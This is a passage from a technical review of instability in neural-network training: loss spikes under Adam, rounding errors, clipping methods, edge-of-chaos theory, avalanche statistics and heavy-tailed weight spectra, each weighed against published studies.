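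Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, show that a slow average can cause spikes even on a parabola, where the curvature never changes. As training approaches the bottom, the slopes shrink and so does v. Dividing by a smaller number makes each step longer relative to the slope, until the steps pass the stability limit. The slopes then grow, but v keeps falling for a while because they are still small compared with the older slopes in the average. In one run with β₂ = 0.99, the steps became unstable at step 782, but v did not begin to rise until step 845, after the loss had spiked. With a much shorter average (β₂ = 0.5) and less momentum, the loss only oscillated slightly.

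The same pattern appeared in larger networks. Lowering β₂ from 0.999 reduced the number of spikes in a language model with 187 million weights. Before one of its spikes, the gradients in some layers shrank, which may help explain why a rising gradient norm gave so little warning in the 375B run. Bai and colleagues found a better warning sign in the curvature along the current gradient, adjusted for Adam's step sizes. In a model with about 10 million weights, this measure stayed above the stability limit for three steps in a row at each of the seven spikes and at no other time.

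Their full proof covers only the parabola, and they have not tracked these quantities in networks much above 200 million weights. The Horizon models already used β₂ = 0.95, so their spikes cannot have been caused by an average that reaches back 1,000 steps, though a shorter delay may have contributed.

### Unequal features in the data

Random noise in training usually averages out in a large network because it pushes the weights in thousands of directions at once. Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, show that the noise can fail to average out when a few features of the data are much larger than the rest. They trained a linear model whose i-th input feature had a typical size of i^(−α). With α = 0.3, the loss diverged without spiking when the learning rate was too high, but with α = 0.9, it spiked repeatedly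 at learning rates just below the point of divergence.

Each feature on its own follows a bell curve, and the heavy tail here comes from the differences between features. These differences also make the curvature of the loss very unequal across directions, so the loss jumps whenever noise pushes the weights in one of the few steep directions. For α above 0.5, the usual proof that noise averages out in a large enough model no longer works. Word frequencies in ordinary language correspond to an α of about 0.5, so language models could plausibly be affected.

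Tian and Paquette also trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights. It trained smoothly with β₂ = 0.95 and spiked with β₂ = 0.999. Two of the spiky runs used the same data in the same order but different starting weights. Their ordinary fluctuations matched, but their spikes came at different steps. As in the 375B run, no single bad batch caused the spikes. A simulation based on the linear model predicted from a saved checkpoint that these runs would be spiky, but it did not account for the full size of the spikes.

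### Rounding errors

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) studies runs that look healthy for most of training and then diverge permanently. It traces the divergence to the last layer, which gives each possible next token a score. Adam tends to push the average score away from zero. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same amount to every score leaves predictions unchanged.

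Developers usually do most of the calculation in a 16-bit format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. This format can represent steps of 1/128 between 1 and 2, but only even numbers between 256 and 512. So as the scores grow, rounding erases the small differences between them that determine the prediction.

The experiments support this account well. In models with 28 million weights, the runs with the lowest precision in the last layer failed before those with the usual mixture of formats. All five runs with 32-bit arithmetic in that layer stayed stable. But Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to provoke failures in small models, and they acknowledge that the results may not carry over fully to large ones. Unlike the brief spikes in the 375B run, these divergences don't end by themselves, so their size depends mostly on when someone stops the run.

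### Which fixes work

In Chen and colleagues' tests, skipping the batch before a spike only postponed the next one. Masking the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed visible spikes but slowed learning. Changes to the training method worked better. The brief spikes in their models became much rarer when the layers that rescale signals had adjustable weights. Each of three methods kept the rounding error small and prevented the late divergences: penalising large scores, subtracting the average from the last layer's weights after each step, and replacing AdamW with a simpler optimiser in that layer.

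Most developers also clip the gradient, which means shortening it whenever its norm exceeds a limit. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, compared ten clipping methods and related techniques on a language model with 19 billion weights. They counted a spike whenever the gradient norm, measured before clipping, was more than twice its median over the previous 100 steps. Their own method, CAST, sets a separate limit for each of the main weight matrices, based on that matrix's recent history. Four of the ten results show how little the number of spikes reveals about their size:

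| Method | Spikes in the gradient norm | Largest norm |
|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1 | 0.5 |
| Standard clipping | 38 | 15.2 |
| ZClip, which looks for unusual norms | 75 | 918.8 |
| GradPower, which raises each slope to a power | 422 | 4.9 |

GradPower had more than five times as many spikes as ZClip, but its largest gradient norm was almost 200 times smaller. Developers who judge a fix by how many spikes it prevents could therefore choose one that leaves the largest spikes. CAST did well on both measures and also reached the lowest loss. However, Li and colleagues ran each method only once, for 5,000 steps, and measured spikes in the gradient rather than the loss.

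### Whether larger models have to spike

These fixes are evidence against the view that spikes are an inevitable result of scale, as is the comparison between the Horizon models, where the 36B model had the fewest episodes. The 375B run had by far the most rollbacks per step, but it differed from the others in more than size. Four of the smaller models used a new technique that rescales signals in separate groups, which limits how large any one signal can become. The limit was about 36 in the 32B model and 78 in the 375B model, which did not use the technique. The 7B model used the technique but was still unstable, perhaps because its learning rate was twice that of the 32B model. With only one run of each design, we cannot separate these influences.

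There are theoretical reasons to expect size to have some effect. If a large network resembles many small ones side by side, as Gess and Heydecker suggest, it has more parts where a spike could start. Methods that prevent spikes in small models also don't always prevent them in large ones. The 375B run combined gradient clipping with a β₂ of 0.95 and still needed 40 rollbacks, 35 of them after a spike.

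Later training of the same 375B model allows a comparison at constant model size. Over a further 57,000 steps, mostly at lower learning rates and on different data, the model had 12 spike episodes on the accepted trajectory. The rate per step was between half and three quarters of the earlier rate, but the largest z was no more than 20, compared with 950 before.

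## How signals grow or fade through a network, before and after training

Loss spikes and the edge of stability both concern training steps, but a network can also be unstable in how it handles a single input. This instability can persist after training, when the weights no longer change. If every layer makes the numbers it receives slightly larger or smaller, the effect compounds with depth.

### Two measures of growth

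*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) defines σ as the ratio of a network's output activity to its input activity, where a layer's activity is the average absolute value of its units' outputs. This σ covers the whole network, whereas σ in the domino model covers one generation of falls. A network with 50 layers and σ = 2 therefore strengthens its signal by only about 1.4% per layer on average.

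For the Lyapunov exponent λ, *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) gives the formula

change after L layers ≈ initial change × e^(λL)

With λ = 0.1, a tiny change grows by a factor of 2.7 over 10 layers and about 22,000 over 100. With λ = −0.1, it shrinks by the same factors.

To measure λ in a real network, Vock and Meisel calculate how much a slight change in each input would change each output. From this they find Λ, the factor by which the network stretches a tiny change in its most sensitive direction. They divide the logarithm of Λ by the number of layers to get λ.

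The most sensitive direction grows at least as much as the average one, so this λ can be above 0 even if the average change neither grows nor fades. For example, in ten wide linear layers whose random weights keep the average change at a constant size, the most sensitive direction still grows about 5.3-fold, which makes λ about 0.17. A slightly positive λ is therefore weak evidence that signals in general are growing.

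### Why very deep networks start near the edge of chaos

Physicists call the boundary at λ = 0 the edge of chaos. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out where it lies in wide networks with random weights. Suppose that each layer has N units and that the weights have variance G/N. Each unit adds up N inputs, so a layer multiplies the squared length of a weak signal by G. Strong signals saturate the units, which lowers the factor. In general, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small random change by

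χ = G × average of (slope of a unit's response)²

and λ, for an average direction, is half the logarithm of χ. The critical value is χ = 1. In a network without biases, which are constants added to each unit's input, this occurs at G = 1.

| | χ below 1 (ordered) | χ = 1 (edge of chaos) | χ above 1 (chaotic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar inputs | Become alike with depth | Converge or separate very slowly | Drift apart |
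| Slopes that training sends back through the layers | Vanish | Keep their size | Explode |

A deep ordered network gives almost the same output for every input, and a deep chaotic one gives very different outputs for nearly identical inputs, so neither is a good starting point for training.

In *Deep Information Propagation* (2016), Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues calculated how deep a network can be before this becomes a problem. On the ordered side, the difference between two inputs fades as e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, where ξ = −1/ln χ. This depth scale is about 9.5 layers at χ = 0.9, 99.5 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at the edge. The slopes also shrink or grow as they pass back from the output. Over 100 layers, their squared size falls to about 0.00003 of the original at χ = 0.9 and grows about 14,000-fold at χ = 1.1.

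Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of many depths on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Training succeeded only when the depth was not much larger than ξ, so a very deep plain network can train only if its initial weights put it close to the edge of chaos. Engineers choose those weights, so this result is not evidence that networks drift toward the edge of chaos during training.

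A network may not be exactly critical even at initialization. Many developers use dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the same input produces different signals on different passes. The signals from two inputs can then never become completely alike. This removes the sharp boundary and keeps ξ finite at every weight scale, so a network with dropout can be quasi-critical at best.

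### Avalanches in untrained networks

λ and σ can locate a boundary, but they do not show whether events near it have power-law sizes. Ghavasieh and colleagues, in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, therefore looked for avalanches in networks with random weights. They feed in a signal of fixed strength and follow it from layer to layer. The avalanche lasts as long as the signal remains stronger than it was at the input. Its duration D is the number of layers it reaches, and its size is the total excess strength over those layers.

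They recorded about four million avalanches in networks with 3,000 layers and between 25 and 1,000 units per layer. The sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude. The density exponents, extrapolated to very wide layers, were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration, so the tail exponents are 0.34 and 0.53. In the widest network, the average size of avalanches with duration D grew as D^1.53, while the exponent relation predicted D^1.59. The average shapes of long and short avalanches overlapped best at γ = 1.58, with an error of 0.11. The exponents are close to those of Barkhausen noise, the crackling a magnet makes as small regions of it flip.

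A simpler process gives nearly the same exponents. While the signal is weak, each layer multiplies its strength by an independent random factor close to 1, so the logarithm of the strength takes a random walk. If the walk has no overall trend, the chance that it stays above its starting point for more than D steps falls as D^(−1/2), and the average area under such an excursion grows as D^(3/2). The tail exponents are then 1/2 for duration and 1/3 for size, and γ is 1.5. The walk loses its trend only at the critical point, so the power law still indicates that point. But this process doesn't require one unit to set off another, the way a toppling cell does in a sandpile. These avalanches probably result from repeated random multiplication.

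Ghavasieh and colleagues also had to tune the networks. For each width, they tried weight scales slightly above the theoretical critical value and kept the one that gave the straightest power law. The correction ranged from 0.03 in the narrowest network to 0.001 in the widest. Tuning is reasonable for studying a critical point, but a self-organising network would have reached the right scale without it.

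They found similar patterns in three ResNets, which are image networks with shortcuts that carry signals past some layers. Here γ was about 2, as in the critical branching process. The power laws were less clean than in the plain networks, and the largest avalanches departed from the trend. These measurements also did not cover training.

### Which starting points allow learning

Most networks along the edge of chaos train poorly unless their biases are very small, so closeness to the edge is not all that matters. Ghavasieh and colleagues explain this with a second quantity, the susceptibility, which measures how much the signal strength deep in a network changes when G changes slightly. Without biases, the susceptibility becomes infinite at the critical point of a very large network. Biases add activity to every layer that does not depend on the input, which makes the peak finite and moves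 it to a somewhat larger G. As the biases grow, the peak gets lower and eventually disappears, although the edge of chaos remains.

The researchers trained 300-layer networks with many combinations of weight scale and bias size. The location of the susceptibility peak had a correlation of 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 with the weight scale at which training began to work. Higher peaks were also correlated with a wider range of workable weight scales, at 0.83 and 0.58. High susceptibility therefore predicts trainability better than closeness to the edge of chaos does. Any two quantities that rise steadily with bias size will be strongly correlated, so the first two correlations are less remarkable than they look.

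Inputs of ordinary size also shift and lower the peak, so even a network without biases is quasi-critical in practice. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near the critical point, because a task has characteristic scales and learning it should move the network away from that point.

### A decade of image classifiers

Vock and Meisel measured 80 trained image classifiers from a public library, all of which had learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They list designs from 2012 to 2022, ranging from AlexNet, an early deep network for images, to vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models.

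By their measure, all 80 models were supercritical, with λ above 0. Later models were closer to the critical point. Publication year had a rank correlation of −0.46 with λ and −0.37 with the distance of σ from 1. More accurate models were also closer to the critical point. The two criticality measures, alone or together, accounted for between 32% and 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for the number of weights and building blocks.

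Part of the trend in λ could come from networks gaining layers over the decade, since the same total amplification gives a smaller λ in a deeper network. A total amplification of 100, for example, gives λ = 0.46 with 10 layers and 0.046 with 100. Vock and Meisel therefore also checked the total amplification Λ, which was lower in the more accurate models, so depth is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

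They also compared older and newer versions of the same architectures. A new training recipe raised accuracy by a median of 2.8 percentage points and brought most of the models closer to the critical point. Differences in architecture can't explain these effects, but the new recipe differed from the old one in many ways. For instance, it increased the number of passes through the data from 90 to 600 and added label smoothing, which trains a network to assign slightly less than full probability to the correct answer. Label smoothing tends to keep the output scores small, which reduces both σ and λ even if signals travel through the earlier layers exactly as before.

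The survey's main weakness as evidence of drift is that it compares designs over ten years, with one measurement for each finished version of a model, so it cannot show which way λ moved during training. Engineers also introduced several of the decade's best-known techniques, including shortcuts between layers and the rescaling of signals, to keep signals stable, and then kept the designs that performed well. This is enough to explain the trend, and it means the developers tune the system. The survey includes no language models, so whether the trend extends to them is unknown.

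### A penalty that holds λ near zero

Vock and Meisel went beyond correlation by adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = usual loss + α × (λ_target − λ)²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They trained small networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, using four common ways of choosing the initial weights. Ordinary training left λ above 0 in every case. With a target of 0, the penalty held λ near 0 throughout training, and accuracy improved for all four choices. Accuracy was highest with λ at 0 and a moderate penalty, since a strong one interfered with learning the digits.

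This is fairly good evidence that λ affects accuracy in small networks, though limiting a network's sensitivity might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to criticality. It is also evidence against self-organisation, because the penalty would have had almost nothing to correct if ordinary training brought these networks to the critical point.

### How λ moves during a training run

Testing for drift requires measuring the same network repeatedly as it trains. Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, did this with a network of nine hidden layers on MNIST. Plain stochastic gradient descent pushed λ further and further above 0. The group had earlier seen a similar shift in networks that learned a long series of tasks. In the newer experiment, a separate rule that pulled λ back towards 0 lowered accuracy, so being closer to the critical point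 does not always improve accuracy.

In *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019), small networks passed from order into chaos during training and performed best near the boundary. Two deep image networks, ResNet and DenseNet, instead approached the boundary from the chaotic side, reached it as their accuracy rose, and then kept switching between order and chaos. *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training* (2021) reports the lowest test loss near the boundary even in a network with a single hidden layer.

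Those two deep networks are the best evidence here that training can bring a network to a critical point and keep it nearby. A stronger test would move such a network away from the critical point partway through training and check whether it returned, as sharpness did when Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate.

In most of the other cases, training seems to move the network through the critical point without keeping it there. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025) tracked this in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*. They trained an LSTM to judge whether film reviews were positive. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and carries its internal state from each word to the next, so time steps play the role of layers. After each pass through the training data, they let the network read a review, made a copy with a slightly altered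 state, and ran both versions for 1,100 more steps without input. The two states converge if the network is ordered and remain apart if it is chaotic.

The LSTM became chaotic after 114 passes, when its test loss was lowest. Wei and colleagues continued training to 1,000 passes, far longer than a developer normally would. In the second half of the run, the test loss rose slowly and dropped suddenly about eight times, and most of the drops came with a change from chaos to order.

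This pattern resembles the slow loading and sudden release of a sandpile, but it may not require any feedback that pulls the network back. Wei and colleagues did not limit the weights, which kept growing. This growth alone could produce all the crossings, just as steadily raising a single parameter in simple one-variable equations leads into chaos and then through narrow windows of order. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), a tutorial review, gives the same account and adds that some drops in loss accompany a change from one kind of chaos to another.

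The crossings also depend on the training settings. Ten runs with a small model and a low learning rate had no such cycles, and the network stayed mostly in the ordered phase. Ten runs with a larger model and a higher learning rate averaged 15.8 cycles. Wei and colleagues caution that any link between this instability and the edge of stability is indirect, because the edge of stability is defined by the learning rate, while the response to a changed input is a property of the model.

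### Larger recurrent networks that stayed subcritical

In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) looked for avalanches in trained LSTMs with 8 to 128 units, again using film reviews. They count a unit as active when it is far from its own average, for example by more than 1.5 standard deviations. An avalanche is an unbroken run of words during which at least one unit is active, and its size is the total number of activations.

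Only the networks with 8 units produced something like a power law, and only near the point in training where they performed best. That distribution had an exponential cut-off, and its exponent varied substantially with the threshold for counting a unit as active. In networks with 16 or more units, the distribution deviated from a power law both early in training and when the networks performed best.

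The definition of an avalanche makes it hard to compare networks of different sizes. If units were independent and their activity followed bell curves, all 8 units of the smallest network would be quiet at about one word in three. All 128 units of the largest would be quiet at about one word in a hundred million, so its avalanches would almost never end. Real units are correlated, which weakens this effect, but the avalanche distributions alone cannot show that the larger networks are further from criticality.

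Better evidence comes from the branching parameter σ, the average number of active units that each active unit leads to at the next word. Ren and Feng estimated it from how quickly the correlation between the network's earlier and later activity falls, which is as σ^τ over a gap of τ words. In the smallest networks, σ rose during training to about 0.9. Larger networks had lower values, and an estimate that used no threshold ranked the networks in the same order.

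These networks therefore moved away from the critical point as they got larger, the opposite of what the drift proposal predicts. However, the largest had only 128 units, and the training method included several measures that keep weights small or limit how much they change. Wei and colleagues used no such measures in their main experiment, which may be why their networks became chaotic.

Ren and Feng also explain how their power law could arise when every review has a branching parameter below 1. The parameter would vary between reviews, and pooling them would give a tail exponent somewhat above the 1/2 of a critical branching process, another case in which pooling different kinds of event changes the tail. The highest values of the parameter would still have to be close to 1 for the power law to extend far.

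### Whether any of these avalanches is a failure

The avalanches in these two studies are not necessarily failures. The random networks studied by Ghavasieh and colleagues had not yet learned a task, so they could not fail at one. Their avalanches are signals that stayed strong, and a deep network needs such signals to learn. In Ren and Feng's networks, an avalanche is a stretch of text that some units respond to unusually strongly. Most of these networks classified about 87% of reviews correctly, so many of the avalanches must have occurred in reviews that the network classified correctly.

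λ also does not by itself imply failures of widely varying size. It describes changes so small that doubling the change doubles the effect, whereas identical grains of sand can cause avalanches of very different sizes. Small disturbances of similar size would have heavy-tailed effects only if the amplification varied enormously from one input to another. A direct test would record the avalanche size and error severity for each input and check whether the largest avalanches occur with the worst errors.

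Wei and colleagues come closest to connecting signal growth with the size of errors. They examined the reviews that their LSTM misjudged, about 75 of the 500 sampled. Late in training, the loss on these reviews rose as the network became more chaotic and fell as it returned towards order. Accuracy hardly changed, so the network made about as many mistakes when it was more chaotic but was more confident in them. The loss was lowest at the edge of chaos and highest well beyond it, which suggests that errors are mildest at the critical point. However, growing weights could have caused both the chaos and the overconfidence.

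## Power laws in trained weights

A layer stretches signals more in some directions than in others. In many trained networks, the amounts of stretching seem to follow a power law, and some researchers have taken this as another sign of a critical state.

### The spectrum of a layer

Suppose a layer's weights form a matrix W with N rows, one for each output, and M columns, one for each input. The layer's correlation matrix is

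X = WᵀW / N

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. X has M eigenvalues, and each belongs to one direction in the space of inputs. If the eigenvalue is u, the layer multiplies the squared length of a signal in that direction by Nu. Together the eigenvalues form the layer's spectrum.

Before training the weights are random, and the spectrum of a large random matrix is known. If the weights are independent, with variance v and no heavy tail of their own, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts practically all the eigenvalues between

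v(1 − √(M/N))² and v(1 + √(M/N))²

With N = 1,000, M = 500 and v = 1, these limits are about 0.09 and 2.9. The largest eigenvalue of a random matrix differs only slightly from the upper limit, so an eigenvalue of 10 in a trained layer was almost certainly produced by training.

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared trained layers with this baseline. In small or old networks, most of the eigenvalues stayed within the random range and a few lay clearly outside it. In AlexNet and nearly every other large network they examined, the spectrum had no such gap and trailed off gradually, much like a power law. They produced the whole progression in a miniature AlexNet by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2, and test accuracy rose as the batch size fell. Regularisation usually means anything that stops a network from just memorising its examples.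 Since training seemed to do this unaided, they called the effect heavy-tailed self-regularisation.

If heavier tails go with better learning, the exponent could measure a network's quality. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, proposed using it to predict which of several similar networks would do best on new examples, without looking at any test data. The usual method is to fit a power law to the upper part of each layer's spectrum and average the exponents over the layers. Such a measure would help people choose between open models whose developers haven't released the training data.

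### A critical state and a preferred exponent

Martin's 2018 article *Power Laws in Deep Learning 2* reported tail exponents between 1 and 3 for the fully connected layers of common pre-trained networks. He noted that a power law can be evidence that a physical system is near a critical point, and mentioned self-organised criticality in real neurons. He suggested that deep networks "may be operating under similar principles", but left the question to future work.

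The smooth change with batch size already counts somewhat against this suggestion, since a critical point normally has a fixed exponent.

*SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) develops a theory in which an ideal layer has a specific tail exponent. It treats the trained layer as a "teacher" and calculates how closely random "student" layers with a similar spectrum would agree with it on average. This gives a quality score that depends only on the eigenvalues. The derivation requires the eigenvalues in the tail to multiply to 1, which the theory treats as one mark of an ideal layer. The other mark, a tail exponent of 1, comes from experience with thousands of pre-trained models. A small three-layer network met both conditions just before its accuracy began to fall.

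| Density exponent, as the papers report it | Tail exponent a | How the theory interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | Above 5 | Undertrained |
| 2 to 6 | 1 to 5 | Well trained, and ideal at the lower end |
| Below 2 | Below 1 | Probably overfitted |

A power law with a = 1 has an infinite mean. The mean eigenvalue of X equals the mean squared weight, so when a is below 1, a few directions account for most of the layer's total squared weight. Martin and Hinrichs describe a = 1 as a boundary between generalising and overfitting and compare it to a critical exponent in physics.

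That boundary is different from the edge of chaos, which separates disturbances that fade from disturbances that grow. Halving every weight in a layer halves every signal that passes through it and divides all its eigenvalues by four, but leaves the exponent unchanged. A network could therefore have the preferred exponent in every layer and be on either side of the edge of chaos.

There is also little sign that training holds layers at the preferred value. Martin and Hinrichs report that 80% to 90% of layers have tail exponents anywhere between 1 and 5. All the layers of the language model Falcon-40B were in this range, while Llama-65B had many above it and a few below.

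Very long training can push a network's tail exponent below the preferred value. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits. Its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the training examples, a delay known as grokking. Much later the test accuracy collapsed, although the network still classified every training example correctly. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that the tail exponent fell below 1 during the same kind of collapse, millions of steps into training. A self-organised critical system would have brought the exponent back up towards the preferred value.

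### Whether the spectra follow a power law

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022), Thamm, Staats and Rosenow accept that the spectra have heavy tails but dispute that the tails follow power laws. They estimated the exponent separately at each point along the tail. Under a power law the estimates would be roughly constant, but in most of the networks they kept changing. They also applied Clauset and colleagues' test to eight layers and could accept a power law in only two. One of them was the third fully connected layer of AlexNet, which Martin had used as his main example in 2018. They concluded that the fitted exponent roughly describes a spectrum but does not measure a real property of its tail.

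Martin and Hinrichs reply that such negative results are likely when researchers do not estimate the exponent and the cut-off together. This does not fully answer the objection, because Clauset and colleagues' procedure does estimate both together. Martin and Hinrichs' own example also shows that the exponent is sensitive to the cut-off. In the third fully connected layer of the image network VGG19, two different cut-offs fit almost equally well but give different exponents. Thamm and colleagues had found a tail exponent of about 1 in the middle of that layer's tail and about 2 at its far end, so the ambiguity is probably a real feature of the spectrum.

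A power law is hard to confirm in a single layer, partly because the layer provides little data. A matrix with 512 columns has only 512 eigenvalues, and perhaps 100 of them are in the tail. If a is 2, the largest of 100 values is typically about 10 times the cut-off, and if a is 3, it is less than 5 times the cut-off. Many different curves look like a power law over such a short range. The eigenvalues of one matrix also tend to be spaced apart, so they aren't the independent observations that the standard tests assume.

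The eigenvalues also depend on the matrix's shape. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a random square matrix with v = 1 has eigenvalues from 0 to 4, while those of a 512 × 100 matrix run only from about 0.3 to 2.1. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that a well-trained 512 × 100 layer can therefore look undertrained. To correct for this, they cut every matrix into blocks of the same proportions and pool the blocks' eigenvalues.

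### How the tails could form

Hodgkinson and Mahoney noted that a heavy-tailed spectrum could arise in two ways. The individual weights could be heavy-tailed, which can result from random multiplication in stochastic gradient descent, or weights of ordinary size could be strongly correlated. Martin and Hinrichs favour the second explanation because the individual weights they examined did not have power-law tails.

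Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, produced heavy-tailed spectra without gradient noise. They trained two-layer networks with full batches on an artificial task whose target depends on a single direction in the input. One large step created one outlying eigenvalue, and its eigenvector tended to line up with the direction the network had to learn. Further steps spread the rest of the spectrum into a heavy tail. With Adam, this took 10 steps at a learning rate of 1 and up to 10,000 at a rate of 0.1.

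In *Dimension-Corrected Hitting Times for Heavy-Tailed Spectral Emergence in Neural Optimizer Dynamics*, Liu (2026) measured the delay in 330 runs of this kind. Doubling the gap between the first outlier and the other eigenvalues shortened the delay by about a third, while doubling the number of inputs lengthened it by about 70%. Plain gradient descent never met Liu's criterion for a heavy tail, although Kothapalli and colleagues had obtained a heavy tail with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 2,000. Liu also proves that Adam's update rule alone doesn't force an outlier to spread into a tail, so the gradients must have some further property that nobody has yet derived.

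Other theories start from different assumptions. *From SGD to Spectra* (Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues, 2025) derives power-law tails from gradient noise combined with the tendency of eigenvalues to repel each other. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (2026) derives a spectrum with a random bulk and a few outliers, which come from the pattern the network is learning. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) takes the word "universality" from the physics of critical points, but its random-matrix model produces power laws without assuming that the network is at a critical point.

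A language model's heavy-tailed spectrum could also come directly from its training text, regardless of its training dynamics. Slides from Calculation Consulting, Martin's firm, show a power law with a tail exponent of 1.2 in a standard statistical analysis of newsgroup posts that involved no gradient descent.

### How well the spectra predict quality

The exponent has been useful in pruning, which means deleting weights to make a model smaller. Hu and colleagues deleted 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights, using the layers' exponents to decide how many to remove from each. Correcting the exponents for matrix shape lowered the pruned model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 96 to 79. The exponent evidently contains some information about which layers matter, whether or not the tail is a true power law.

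Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, tested a different measure, which they derived from Bayesian statistics and calculated from the last layer alone. Lower values should mean a better model. The measure's rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 across six Pythia language models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion to 397 billion weights. The older exponent-based measures did much worse on the image classifiers. None of the measures worked for vision transformers or for networks that use dropout just before the last layer.

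The results for language models are weaker than they look. With only six models, a measure unrelated to quality would by chance match or beat the Qwen3.5 result about one time in 20 and the Pythia result about one time in 11. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, so anything that changes steadily with size would correlate with accuracy.

The result for image classifiers also doesn't clearly support the idea that heavier tails are better. In that comparison, the new measure depends only on the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean, and it is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. The more accurate classifiers therefore tended to have more even spectra in their last layers. Small eigenvalues affect this ratio as much as large ones, so it isn't purely a measure of the tail.

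To explain the role of heavy tails, Wilson and colleagues fit the spectra with a distribution whose far end falls exponentially, so it isn't a pure power law. In their theory, one degree of heaviness is best, and image networks that moved away from it during training had higher test errors. Liu likewise found that the networks with the heaviest tails didn't consistently have the lowest test error.

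### From eigenvalues to failures

Even a perfect power law in a layer's spectrum would describe how much a fixed weight matrix stretches inputs along different directions. Connecting it to the sizes of failures over time requires a further argument.

In the simplest such argument, each disturbance to a layer's input would have the same strength and lie along one of the layer's own M directions, chosen at random. The squared effects would then be proportional to the eigenvalues and have the same tail exponent a, so the effects themselves would have a tail exponent of 2a. At the preferred value of a = 1, the exponent is 2, a fairly heavy tail, although the largest eigenvalue sets a firm upper limit on the size of the effects.

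But a disturbance in an arbitrary direction is a mix of all the layer's directions, so its squared effect is a weighted average of all the layer's eigenvalues. Even if one eigenvalue dominates this average, the probability of a large squared effect from a random disturbance falls about exponentially with its size. The argument works only if real disturbances tend to line up with single directions and hit the extreme ones often enough. It also needs evidence that large changes inside the network lead to severe errors in its output.

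Nobody seems to have made this argument for trained networks. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* comes closest to linking the exponent to a failure, the collapse of test accuracy after grokking, but it gives no distribution of failure sizes. It also rates the exponent as a weaker warning sign than "correlation traps", which are outlying eigenvalues that remain after researchers shuffle the entries of the weight matrix.

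Two network models link heavy-tailed connection strengths to criticality. *Edge of chaos and avalanches in neural networks* (2019) finds that power-law connection strengths lead to a gradual transition to chaos and to avalanches with power-law sizes and durations. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) finds that heavier-tailed connections keep a network near the edge of chaos over a wider range of overall connection strength, so it needs less exact tuning. But the individual weights in both models are heavy-tailed, which Martin and Hinrichs did not find in trained layers. The avalanches in the first model are also bursts of activity, which need not be errors.

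An experiment could directly test for a link between heavy-tailed weight spectra and severe errors. *HTMuon* (2026) modifies the Muon optimiser to give weight matrices heavier-tailed spectra. Researchers could train matched networks with and without the modification, choose pairs with equal average accuracy, and compare their most severe errors. They would also need to check for unusually large individual weights, because Martin and Hinrichs warn that the easiest way to give a matrix a heavy-tailed spectrum is to make a few of its entries very large.

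## Models in which learning organises itself to a critical state

A heavy-tailed spectrum describes a network after training but doesn't show what brought it to that state. Several physicists and neuroscientists have proposed mechanisms that would make a learning system critical without outside tuning. Some add a feedback rule to the network, and others argue that ordinary training is enough. A sandpile needs a slow drive, a threshold, a spreading rule and feedback to become critical, so the main question about each model is where these four parts come from.

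### A network that stays critical while its connections change

*Critical Drift in a Neuro-Inspired Adaptive Network* (Sormunen, Gross and Saramäki, 2022) simulates networks of up to 100,000 nodes joined by one-way links. A firing node can trigger any inactive node it links to, and must then recover before it can fire again. Activity dies out if the nodes have few links and continues indefinitely if they have many. With the rates used in the paper, the boundary between these two outcomes in a random network is at about 2.2 outgoing links per node.

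Two slow rules then change the links. New links appear between random nodes, and firing nodes lose incoming links. Links therefore accumulate while the network is quiet and disappear while it is active, much as grains do in a sandpile. Networks that started on either side of the boundary moved to it and stayed there.

The average number of links kept rising even after that. The nodes that fire most tend to receive the most signals, so the second rule mostly removes links that carry a lot of activity, while the first rule adds links of only average importance. The network therefore needs more and more links to stay equally excitable. To check that it was still critical, Sormunen and colleagues froze it at several moments, added or removed a few links at random, and recorded the largest avalanches that eventually died out. These avalanches were largest when the number of links was close to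 what the network already had. The distribution of avalanche sizes also stayed the same throughout.

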